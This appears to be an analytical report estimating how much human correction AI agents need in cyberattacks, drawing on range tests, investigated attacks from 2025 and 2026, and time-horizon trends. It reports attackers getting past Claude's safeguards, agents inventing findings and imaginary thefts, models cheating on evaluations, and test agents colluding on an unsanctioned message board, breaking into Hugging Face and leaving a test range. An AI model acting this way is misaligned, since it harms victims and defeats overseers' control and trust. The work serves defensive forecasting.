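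Ranges that don't penalize noise also don't measure stealth, a weakness that has barely changed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

How much these biases matter depends on the target. A small firm with no security team is similar to the range, because nobody responds to alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. For such targets, the completed runs are fairly direct evidence that an attack can succeed without human correction. They are much weaker evidence about a large company with people watching its network around the clock.

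Zero Energy closes only part of the gap. Its goal was still narrow, and it had no real users, no cloud services for managing accounts and none of the old equipment that builds up in most companies. Zorz reports that AISI considers a network without cloud services unusual today.

### Tests with active defenders

None of the range results above comes from a network where a defender was responding to the attack. Zero Energy includes automated protection on individual machines, but it has no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. In the spring AISI announced plans for ranges with live monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

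Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, describe a test in which an AI defender reads activity logs from the target machines and tries to detect the attacking agent in real time. They observe that evaluators typically use static targets, which neither detect nor respond to attacks, so agents' behaviour against an intelligent defence remains untested. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for evaluations with active defenders.

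In tests with an active defender, the number of human corrections could rise or fall. A defender who closes an account makes part of the agent's notes out of date, and an agent that fails to notice may need a person to point it out. But a quick response can also end the attack before anyone has time to correct the agent, which would lower the number of corrections. Comparing success rates with and without the defender would help to show whether the defence caused a fall in corrections.

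In RAND's study, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Testers who don't reset a network between runs could mistake inherited progress for a model's own work.

### Measuring correction directly

To find out how much a failing agent lacks, researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a person.

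*AutoPenBench* (2024) tested an agent on penetration-testing tasks with and without a person's help. The agent solved 21% of the tasks alone and 64% with help. On tasks based on real-world flaws, help raised the rate from 9% to 73%. The agent found the weakness in all of these real-world tasks with help, but in only half of them alone. Much of the benefit therefore came before the attack itself began.

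Across all the tasks, the agent succeeded only with human help in about 43% and failed even with help in 36%. In some of those failures, the assisted agent went wrong in the same way as the agent working alone. Assuming that a person could have prevented every unaided failure would therefore exaggerate the value of human help. The comparison also combines correction with other guidance, and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents.

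*PentestAgent* (2024) compared an autonomous agent with PentestGPT, a tool that requires a person to give feedback and make decisions. With both running on GPT-3.5, the autonomous agent gathered information in 220 seconds and PentestGPT took 1,199. The comparison mainly illustrates that waiting for a person takes time. It can't isolate what the person contributed, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

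More recent evidence is self-reported. In Yu and colleagues' survey for *Beyond Automation*, the 60 penetration testers who delegated the most mainly gave an AI a whole goal and let it plan and carry out the steps under supervision. Of these, 46 (77%) said that it still required some human intervention. Their answers cover every kind of intervention, and nobody tested whether the work would have failed without the intervention.

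Graded hints would measure more precisely how much help an agent needs. Testers write a series of hints in advance, from vague to specific, and release the next one only when the agent stalls. For the agent that listed a company's computers but missed a whole floor, the mildest hint would be that the list contains an error, a stronger one would be that it is incomplete, and the strongest would name the missing floor. If the mildest hint is enough, the agent needs somebody to notice the problem but not to solve it, and a simple automatic check might do. If only the strongest hint works, the agent needs help from a person who knows the building.

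A still better design would save the agent's state when it stalls, then continue from that point in separate runs with more tokens, a hint, or a person who may only correct errors. Testers would also run a fresh attempt from the start for comparison, and would record the person's minutes as well as the result. This would separate failures that need a human from those that need only more tokens or another attempt, which an ordinary success rate cannot do.

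Public results of this kind are very scarce. Of the studies above, only *AutoPenBench* compares one agent alone and with a person across a set of tasks, and it is two years old. Zorz notes that AISI expects human steering could improve results on Zero Energy, but that it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra there with human help would reveal little, because it already has 12 completions out of 12 and a person could only save time or money. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol would reveal more, because it failed every time and nobody has reported how many hints it would have needed to finish.

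## What investigated attacks of 2025 and 2026 show

Testers on a cyber range decide in advance that nobody will help the agent, but real attackers can help as much as they like. Investigated attacks therefore show which work attackers chose to leave to humans. These attacks are much harder to measure than range tests, because the evidence comes mainly from user accounts that AI companies have banned and servers that attackers left exposed. None of the reports below lists every human intervention, and only one says how many minutes the operator spent.

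### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it, a case Anthropic labels GTG-2002. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

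The criminal gave much of the direction before the agent started, in a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods, priorities among targets and a checklist for each new network. Within those limits, Claude chose how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also analysed victims' stolen financial records to set the ransoms.

Anthropic wrote in August that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Three months later, it wrote that in its summer cases humans were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". These descriptions give very different impressions of the same case, but both could be true if the criminal picked the line of work and steered each intrusion while Claude filled in the details.

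The criminal directed Claude heavily but did not have to approve many of its actions. According to a simulated session summary in the August report, the criminal had turned off confirmations, so Claude could act without asking. A separate simulated summary lists a request to repair attack tools, which may have been a correction, and several targets that the criminal had abandoned. Simulated summaries are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with attackers sometimes dropping a difficult target instead of helping the agent.

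It is also unclear whether Claude corrected itself when its first attempts to hide malicious software from security products failed. Claude then supplied other methods, but the criminal may have pointed out the failures, which would make the correction partly human.

### What people did in GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

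People chose the targets and had to get past Claude's safeguards before the work could begin. The attackers' software then divided each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several Claude agents and kept track of progress. The operators came back at three main points:

- They approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation.
- They approved the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines.
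- They decided which data to take and keep.

They also approved access to particularly sensitive systems. The often-quoted count of four to six decision points per campaign does not appear in Anthropic's full report, but choosing a target, making these three decisions and occasionally approving access to a sensitive system would add up to about that many.

Most of these interventions were formally authorizations. The attackers had built the approval points, and the agents could have continued without them. But the operators reviewed Claude's findings before approving anything, and some findings were false, so a review could also include correction.

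In its false findings, Claude either claimed to have credentials that did not work or presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. An automatic test could replace the operator more easily for the first kind of error than for the second, because an agent discovers that a credential is bad as soon as it tries to log in, although the failed login may alert a defender. The second kind can go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads the finding.

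Claude also saved the operators some work by keeping track of operations over several days and writing detailed records, so nobody had to reconstruct what had happened before resuming. Anthropic found evidence that the operators later handed their access to other teams. The published figures probably don't include the human work those teams did.

### Working through the GTG-1002 figures

Anthropic gives times for two phases of the campaign. In the table below, the operator's share is the operator's time divided by the operator's and Claude's combined time.

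| Phase | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share, full range | Operator's share, matching short with short and long with long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14.3% | 3.2–4.0% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14.3% | 4.0–5.3% |

The full range of roughly 1% to 14% assumes that the quickest review could follow the longest run, and the slowest review the shortest run. If longer runs take longer to review, the share is about 3–5%. Anthropic labels both phases as examples and does not say whether the times are averages.

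It also estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. That is well above 3–5%, but both figures can be right. If we take the longest times, Claude worked for 10 hours across the two phases and the operator for 30 minutes, so the operator's share was 4.8%. Adding 37 minutes of human work would raise that share to 10%, and adding two hours instead would raise it to 20%. Choosing the target, getting past the safeguards and checking results elsewhere in the operation could easily take that long.

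The word "effort" is a bigger problem. Anthropic says that AI did 80–90% of the "tactical work" and that people supplied 10–20% of "total effort". These add up to 100%, but total effort includes strategy and tactical work does not. Counting actions would give yet another figure. If Claude made 5,000 requests during an intrusion and a person made five decisions, the human share would be 0.1%.

The minutes are more useful than the percentages for estimating capacity. Based on the matched times, one operator could in theory supervise 19 to 31 intrusions at once during these two phases, though this is an upper limit that ignores delays. The campaign had about 30 targets, so a very small team might have been enough.

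None of this shows how much time operators spent on correction. In a ten-minute review, an operator might have spent the whole time confirming correct results, or nine minutes working out why a credential reported by the agent failed.

### Doubts about the claim

Some security researchers did not believe the campaign had been so autonomous. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get AI models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users got refusals, flattery and hallucinations. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

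Anthropic reports that Claude resisted at first and invented results, and that the attackers breached only a handful of about 30 targets, which partly answers Tentler. AI can do 80–90% of the work in a campaign and still do a lot of it badly. An attacker who can run many attempts in parallel does not need a model that does what they want every time.

Beaumont's point is correct, and Anthropic agrees with it. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and their own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. But the disputed claim was about who did the work, and an attack that uses existing tools may still be automated.

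The 80–90% figure is harder to defend. Anthropic bases it on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, too many for a person to have typed each one, but a person could still have repaired the agents between bursts. Anthropic has not explained how it derived the figure from this evidence. The November report also contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have checked against their own records.

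Later reports make it much less likely that GTG-1002 was a misreading of ordinary scripted activity, though they don't confirm the 80–90% figure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and it does include technical indicators for several cases. Google's own investigators have also described attackers who delegate long sequences of work to agents.

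### The attackers of 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from attackers using Claude as a programming assistant to groups of agents attacking several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. Across these operations, people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, turning stolen data into money and reviewing results.

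These were the most notable cases Anthropic found, not typical ones. The cyberattacks used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The amount of help these attackers gave is therefore a poor guide to how much help the strongest models would need.

#### Repairing the workflow

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and reworked any that the products flagged. Anthropic reports that a person made each targeting decision, but otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated workflows.

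This kind of correction is easy to miss in logs. Suppose a workflow fails the same way every time it runs, until a person spends ten minutes rewriting its instructions. If it then runs 100 times without trouble, the human correction averages six seconds per run. The logs of those 100 runs would show no corrections, although every run would have failed without the rewrite.

It also complicates the definition of correction. A person who rewrites the instructions because an agent keeps failing is correcting it, but a person who rewrites them to pursue a new kind of target is directing it, and Anthropic does not separate the two cases.

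#### Operators who could not have corrected much

GTG-50014 is a set of criminals that Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They often gave the AI a general goal, such as stealing data from a list of organisations, and let it work until it finished. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that agents performed nearly all of the work.

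Very often, the operators may not have understood the networks they were attacking. If so, they could have told an agent to try again or move on, but could not have explained how it had misread the victim's systems. When such an attack succeeds, either the agent did not need expert correction or it repaired its own mistakes.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe. The activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. Agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from other AI models. The case shows how much one person could attempt, but the other 28 targets are hard to interpret, because the activist may have failed there because the agents lacked a needed correction, lost interest, or never made a serious attempt.

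#### Automated and hands-on work side by side

Comparing an attacker's unattended operations with the same attacker's hands-on ones would help show what the person adds. Two of Anthropic's cases come close to allowing that comparison.

In GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Their agents looked for software flaws around the clock, and some kept working while the operators were away. A separate group of 13 agents collected public documents on a schedule. The operators mainly built the system, used what it produced, and handled intrusions once it had found a way in.

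The operators did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although the automated workflows also attacked organisations abroad. The group took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Taken literally, Anthropic's description implies that nobody worked hands-on in that theft. That would be good evidence that the agents could steal records unaided, but Anthropic doesn't say this directly. It also doesn't explain why the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. They may have cared more about those targets, or found them harder.

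GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, ran two kinds of operation. In the first, the criminal defined the scope for each target, and agents worked through it and re-tested their findings before reporting them. GTG-1002's operators still had to check for false claims themselves. In the second, agents tested and attacked web applications with no human supervision.

Anthropic does not give a success rate for either kind, so the comparison cannot show how much the person's involvement helped. It does report one clear failure, in which the criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and none worked. The effort included attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Better correction might not have changed the outcome, since some targets are well defended.

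Attacks with little automation still caused serious harm. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations that a person directed at every step.

### Google's six-hour case

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal passwords and other credentials from third parties. According to CyberInsider's summary of findings from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. The agents built and launched the campaign in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that thousands of credentials were compromised. SecurityWeek links the case to a group called TeamPCP, while the other accounts describe only a financially motivated attacker.

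According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the six hours cover planning, building and carrying out the theft. They do not include the first break-in, so they are not the length of a whole attack.

Morris writes in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that attackers are now deploying agents that can respond to errors and carry on with limited human input. In this case, the human time could have been anywhere from a few minutes, if one person wrote the instructions and left, to at most six hours, if that person watched the whole campaign. The published accounts don't show which is closer to what happened.

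Google did not treat the case as fully autonomous. According to SiliconANGLE, Google said in its September report that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. It had caught one suspected Chinese espionage group trying to design such a system with Google's Gemini model, but the group had not succeeded in building it.

### ARTEX and imagined thefts

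ARTEX is one of several agent frameworks made for penetration testing. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (late October 2026) warns that attackers are using it and similar frameworks for intrusions at machine speed.

The security company Check Point studied how attackers had used ARTEX. The agents received 292 objectives and produced 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective, with no further prompts from a person. The attackers made no money, and some of the thefts the agents reported had not happened.

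These operations needed at least one kind of human correction that they didn't get, because nobody told the agents that some of the thefts they reported had not happened. An analyst who judged the operations only by their logs would see a complete success for automation, since people supplied no corrections after setting the objectives.

The lack of money is harder to interpret. The agents may have failed to take anything valuable, in which case better technical correction might have helped. Or they may have stolen useful data that nobody sold. In Anthropic's cases, turning data into money was among the jobs people still did, so human direction could have been missing as much as correction.

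The message count doesn't measure useful work either, because an agent that repeats a failed action 500 times produces more messages than one that succeeds on the second attempt.

### Exploitation with nobody in the loop

Google changed its assessment two months later, on 16 November 2026, when it announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run end to end by AI. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that a system the researchers call exploit_agent looked for flaws that software updates had just fixed, wrote attacks on them and launched them automatically. It targeted systems whose owners had not yet installed the updates.

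Investigators found the system on an exposed server, next to data stolen from victims. The system would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for these decisions, since no one had to approve an attack or had a planned chance to stop it.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that still depended on several human choices. Somebody had to connect it to several AI models and choose popular web software as its target. A comment in Russian marked where whoever set up the system should enter the access keys for the models. Somebody also had to run the server and, eventually, decide what to do with the stolen data.

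A person may also have chosen the victims. The data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which could reflect a deliberate choice or just where the system found outdated software.

These choices are direction and preparation. They don't count as interventions if people made them before the attack started, so "no human in the loop" can accurately describe an attack that people planned.

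The extent of the automation is less certain. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access, but the published accounts do not establish whether an agent or a person ran them. The evidence for unattended work is therefore stronger for the phases up to entry than for those after it.

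The success rate is also unknown. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data suggests that some attacks worked without correction, but without a count of failures, nobody can tell whether the system succeeded in half of its attempts or one in ten thousand.

This kind of attack also needs less correction than most. A software update shows roughly where the flaw was, and the same flaw may exist on many websites. If an attack fails on one, the system can move to the next. After two flaws in the PHP programming language were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and many were probably AI-generated. An attacker who can generate exploits this easily has little reason to repair the ones that fail.

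Riley reports that agents left to run without restrictions leave conspicuous traces, which makes them easier to detect for now. An operator attacking thousands of interchangeable websites can accept that risk, but a spy who needs to stay inside one ministry for a year would probably still want a person to restrain the agent.

Google's other November cases involved less automation. One attacker used an open-source framework called CAIRN for separate steps of an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a customised version of PentAGI, a similar framework, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses between late August and early October. A scan only finds possible ways in, so that case shows little about whether the agents could have completed an attack.

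### An upper limit on human time

Even when nobody recorded how long an operator worked, the number of targets can limit how much time the operator could have spent on each one. The calculation assumes that one person worked eight hours a day and did nothing else.

- The criminal in GTG-2002 affected at least 17 organisations in a month, which allows at most about 14 hours for each.
- VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. That allows a little under two hours per operation.
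- The criminal in GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, which allows about 64 minutes per company.

These limits do not form a trend because they are based on counts of different things: organisations potentially affected in the first case, operations in the second, and attempts that failed to reach their main goal in the third. An operator could also have worked longer days or had help. VULONE, a security vendor, is the only source for the case it reported.

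Still, these limits mean that the operator VULONE describes could not have spent a full working day correcting each intrusion. If the agents needed that much help, most intrusions must have gone without it. The actual time spent on corrections may have been far lower, because the same total also included building tools and reading stolen data.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the incident and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

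People had given the agents a cybersecurity evaluation to complete, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, approved the attack or corrected it. Otto notes that the attack did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can break into a real company's systems without human help. It is weaker evidence of how many corrections a typical attacker would need, since few attackers could run hundreds of advanced agents together. A large group of agents may also get past one agent's error because another tries something different, much as repeated attempts can replace human correction.

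In August, AISI disclosed that agents had left the boundary of its range test, also without an attacker directing them. In both incidents, no human made the intervention that would have stopped the agents, and a forecaster who counts only corrections that help an attack would not record this.

### The cases compared

In the table, "not reported" means that the answer is unclear from public accounts, not that it is zero. The entries for correction needed are judgements based on each operation's outcome. They are most reliable where the operation succeeded with little help, and least reliable where it failed or nobody published a success rate.

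| Case | Direction | Authorization | Correction supplied | Correction apparently needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | Standing instructions and guidance during attacks | Apparently little | Probably some, not counted | Unknown | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| GTG-1002, espionage | People chose the targets | Before exploitation, use of stolen credentials and final theft | Checks of Claude's claims | At least the detection of false results | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions |
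| GTG-20006, espionage | A person made each targeting decision | Not reported | Changes to workflows | Occasional workflow repairs | More than 20 organisations targeted, with large thefts from several |
| GTG-50014, data theft | General goals | Not reported | Not reported | Probably little in the fastest thefts | Over 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours in one case |
| GTG-10007, espionage | People built and aimed the workflows | Not reported | Possibly some, during hands-on work in China | Unknown | About 50 targets, several confirmed thefts or intrusions |
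| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | The operator set the scope for each target in one workflow | None in the unattended workflow | Not reported | Unknown | No access to the unreleased model |
| GTG-50029, political activism | One person chose the targets | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Google's six-hour case | A prompt and agent instructions | Not reported | Not reported | Probably little | Thousands of stolen credentials |
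| ARTEX, studied by Check Point | 292 objectives | None after the start | None | At least the detection of imaginary thefts | No money gained |
| exploit_agent | People set up the system and chose the software to attack | None for exploitation | None reported for exploitation | Unknown, with no published success rate | Stolen data found, number of victims undisclosed |
| Hugging Face break-in | Testers set an evaluation, not this target | None | None | None for the break-in | Agents broke into a real company |
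| AI Security Institute range test | Testers set a task inside the range | None for leaving it | None reported | Unknown | Agents acted outside the test boundary |

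## Estimating how fast the need for correction falls

No public data track the number of human corrections across comparable attacks over time, so analysts have to infer how fast the need for them is falling. Range tests record how far agents get without help, and investigators of real attacks seldom know how often the operator stepped in. The most useful substitute is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. Researchers have tracked it for cyber tasks since 2025. Range scores and records of how often people interrupt agents in ordinary work provide a partial check on estimates based on it.

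### How researchers build a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success at each length. The agent's 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR then plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve to get a doubling time.

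A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for somebody new to the work, such as a contractor on the first day, and METR expects a professional who already knows the project to be quicker. This baseline probably suits intrusions better than office work, because an outside attacker also starts without knowing the network.

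AISI applies the method to self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon and gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

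### The published doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. The British government repeated the figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

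AISI treats the change from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, although both estimates are based on few models, and the earlier one on even fewer. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, made a separate estimate with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study covered 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours with two million tokens.

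For software tasks, a broader field that includes some of the same skills, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens it to 4 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
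| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results, analysed by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The recent estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They all use METR's method and cover many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect them all.

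Doubling times are also safer to compare than the horizons themselves. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes Peters's earlier study from June 2025, which found a doubling time of roughly 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. Lyptus, which Peters later founded, estimated a horizon of about 3 hours for February's models. Treating the two horizons as one trend would imply a doubling every 1.6 months, three times as fast as either study found. The later study used different tasks and new human timings, which probably account for much of the jump.

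### Token limits and tests that are too easy

The token limit makes results comparable over time, but it also lowers the scores. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million, and an attacker can use more than ten million.

Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because the curve never falls to 80%. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the limit in place.

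METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR warns on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate.

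These problems matter most for the newest models. A range that takes an expert 20 hours is longer than any task in AISI's suite, so using a time horizon to predict success on it means extrapolating.

Cheating could push the estimates in the other direction, because a model that gets the answer improperly may look as if it needs less help than it does. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR checks suspicious runs by hand and rescores them, which reduces the error in its estimates.

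### Estimates since May 2026

The most important later result is that the trend is steeper when models can use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. The 2.9-month figure is only a rough guide, because AISI did not publish it and AISI's comparison covers a shorter period than the 4.7-month estimate.

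The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For the best models at the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, and in an earlier study with Irregular, AISI explained that many of them levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their work, recover from failures and plan ahead. Tests with a small budget therefore miss much of the improvement in self-correction, the ability an analyst most wants to measure.

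Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The newer version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can build an attack on a known flaw, so the index measures little of the rest of an intrusion.

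AISI's list of publications contained no newer doubling time in late November. The next major evidence came on 1 December with the Zero Energy results, which prompted NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A perfect score on one range shows that the models improved greatly, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

### Converting a horizon into expected stops

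Operators want to know how often an agent will need help, but a horizon gives a success rate. Ord's half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, which makes it simple to convert the success rate into how often the agent will need help.

A "stop" is a failure that the agent does not repair. This estimate assumes that a person fixes each stop so that the agent can carry on. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing h hours of work (measured in human expert time) without a stop, it averages ln(2) ÷ h, or about 0.693 ÷ h, stops per hour. Over a 20-hour operation, the expected number of stops is 0.693 × 20 ÷ h.

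| 50% horizon | Expected stops in 20 hours of work | Chance of finishing with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4.6 | 1% |
| 6 hours | 2.3 | 10% |
| 12 hours | 1.2 | 31% |
| 24 hours | 0.6 | 56% |

Each time the horizon doubles, the number of stops halves. On these assumptions, if horizons double every 4.7 months, the need for correction halves every 4.7 months too. From a starting point of 4.6, the number of stops would fall in a year to 1.6 with a doubling time of 8 months, 1.1 with 5.7 months and 0.8 with 4.7 months.

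The expected number of stops can also be calculated from a range score, without a horizon. If stops occur at a constant rate and an attempt succeeds only when it has none, the success rate is e^(−s), where s is the expected number of stops per attempt, so s = −ln(success rate). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in 10% of attempts, the early version of Mythos Preview in 30% and the newer version in 60%. These rates imply about 2.3, 1.2 and 0.5 stops per attempt.

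With only ten runs per model, the results are very uncertain. A model that completes 3 runs in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to 2.7 stops at the low end and 0.4 at the high end.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If operations follow the same pattern, an average of 0.7 stops would combine some targets that need nobody with others that need a person every time, perhaps someone with a skill the agent lacks altogether.

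The conversion is therefore better for estimating a trend than for planning a particular operation. It also counts stops, not minutes.

### Why models passed the 20-hour range early

In February 2026, the best models in the Lyptus study had horizons of about three hours. Reaching 20 hours would take 2.7 more doublings, which would happen around the middle of 2027 if each took 5.7 months, or around March 2027 at AISI's 4.7 months. But Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, when the Lyptus trend implied a success rate of about 3%. In May, the newer version completed it in more than half of its runs, roughly a year ahead of the trend.

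The token budget explains much of the difference. Each attempt at the range could use up to 100 million tokens, fifty times the budget used for the three-hour figure, and AISI found that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million. If the Lyptus trend starts instead from the 10.5-hour horizon that GPT-5.3 Codex reached with ten million tokens, it reaches 20 hours in about July 2026, only two months late.

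AISI's own figures support a similar conclusion. If a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and fails at a constant rate, it should finish 20 hours of work about 11% of the time. The 14-hour horizon measured at 50 million tokens predicts 73%. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that the two best models completed 6 and 7 runs in 10. The horizon measured with the larger budget predicts these results much better, although the close match may be partly luck, since 14 hours is longer than any task in AISI's suite.

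Epoch AI's index suggests that Mythos Preview was also unusually good. One exceptional model can score above a trend without changing the trend's slope, so we will need results from several more models to tell whether progress has sped up.

The range may also be easier than a single task of the same length. It divides 20 hours of expert work into 32 steps, an average of about 38 minutes each. METR excludes long tasks that people could trivially split into independent pieces, because the total length of such tasks overstates their difficulty. The range's steps depend on one another, so they aren't independent pieces in that sense. But an agent that finishes a step has a definite result to build on, which it might not have 38 minutes into a single 20-hour task. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate, and if the true figure were 12 hours, the models would have been less far ahead of the trend.

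The choice of budget affects the forecast more than the choice between 4.7 and 5.7 months. An analyst who used the low-budget horizon in February would have expected 4.6 stops in a 20-hour operation. An analyst who used the 10.5-hour horizon would have expected 1.3 for the same model.

### What interventions in ordinary work add

Ordinary work is the only setting with a published count of interventions over time. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over four months in late 2025. At a steady rate, interventions per session would halve every 5.6 months.

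That is very close to the doubling times for cyber horizons, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the staff figure comes from only two points in time at one company. The need for correction on the same work fell faster than the figure suggests if staff gave Claude harder work in December, and more slowly if they had only come to trust it more, although their success rate on difficult tasks also rose.

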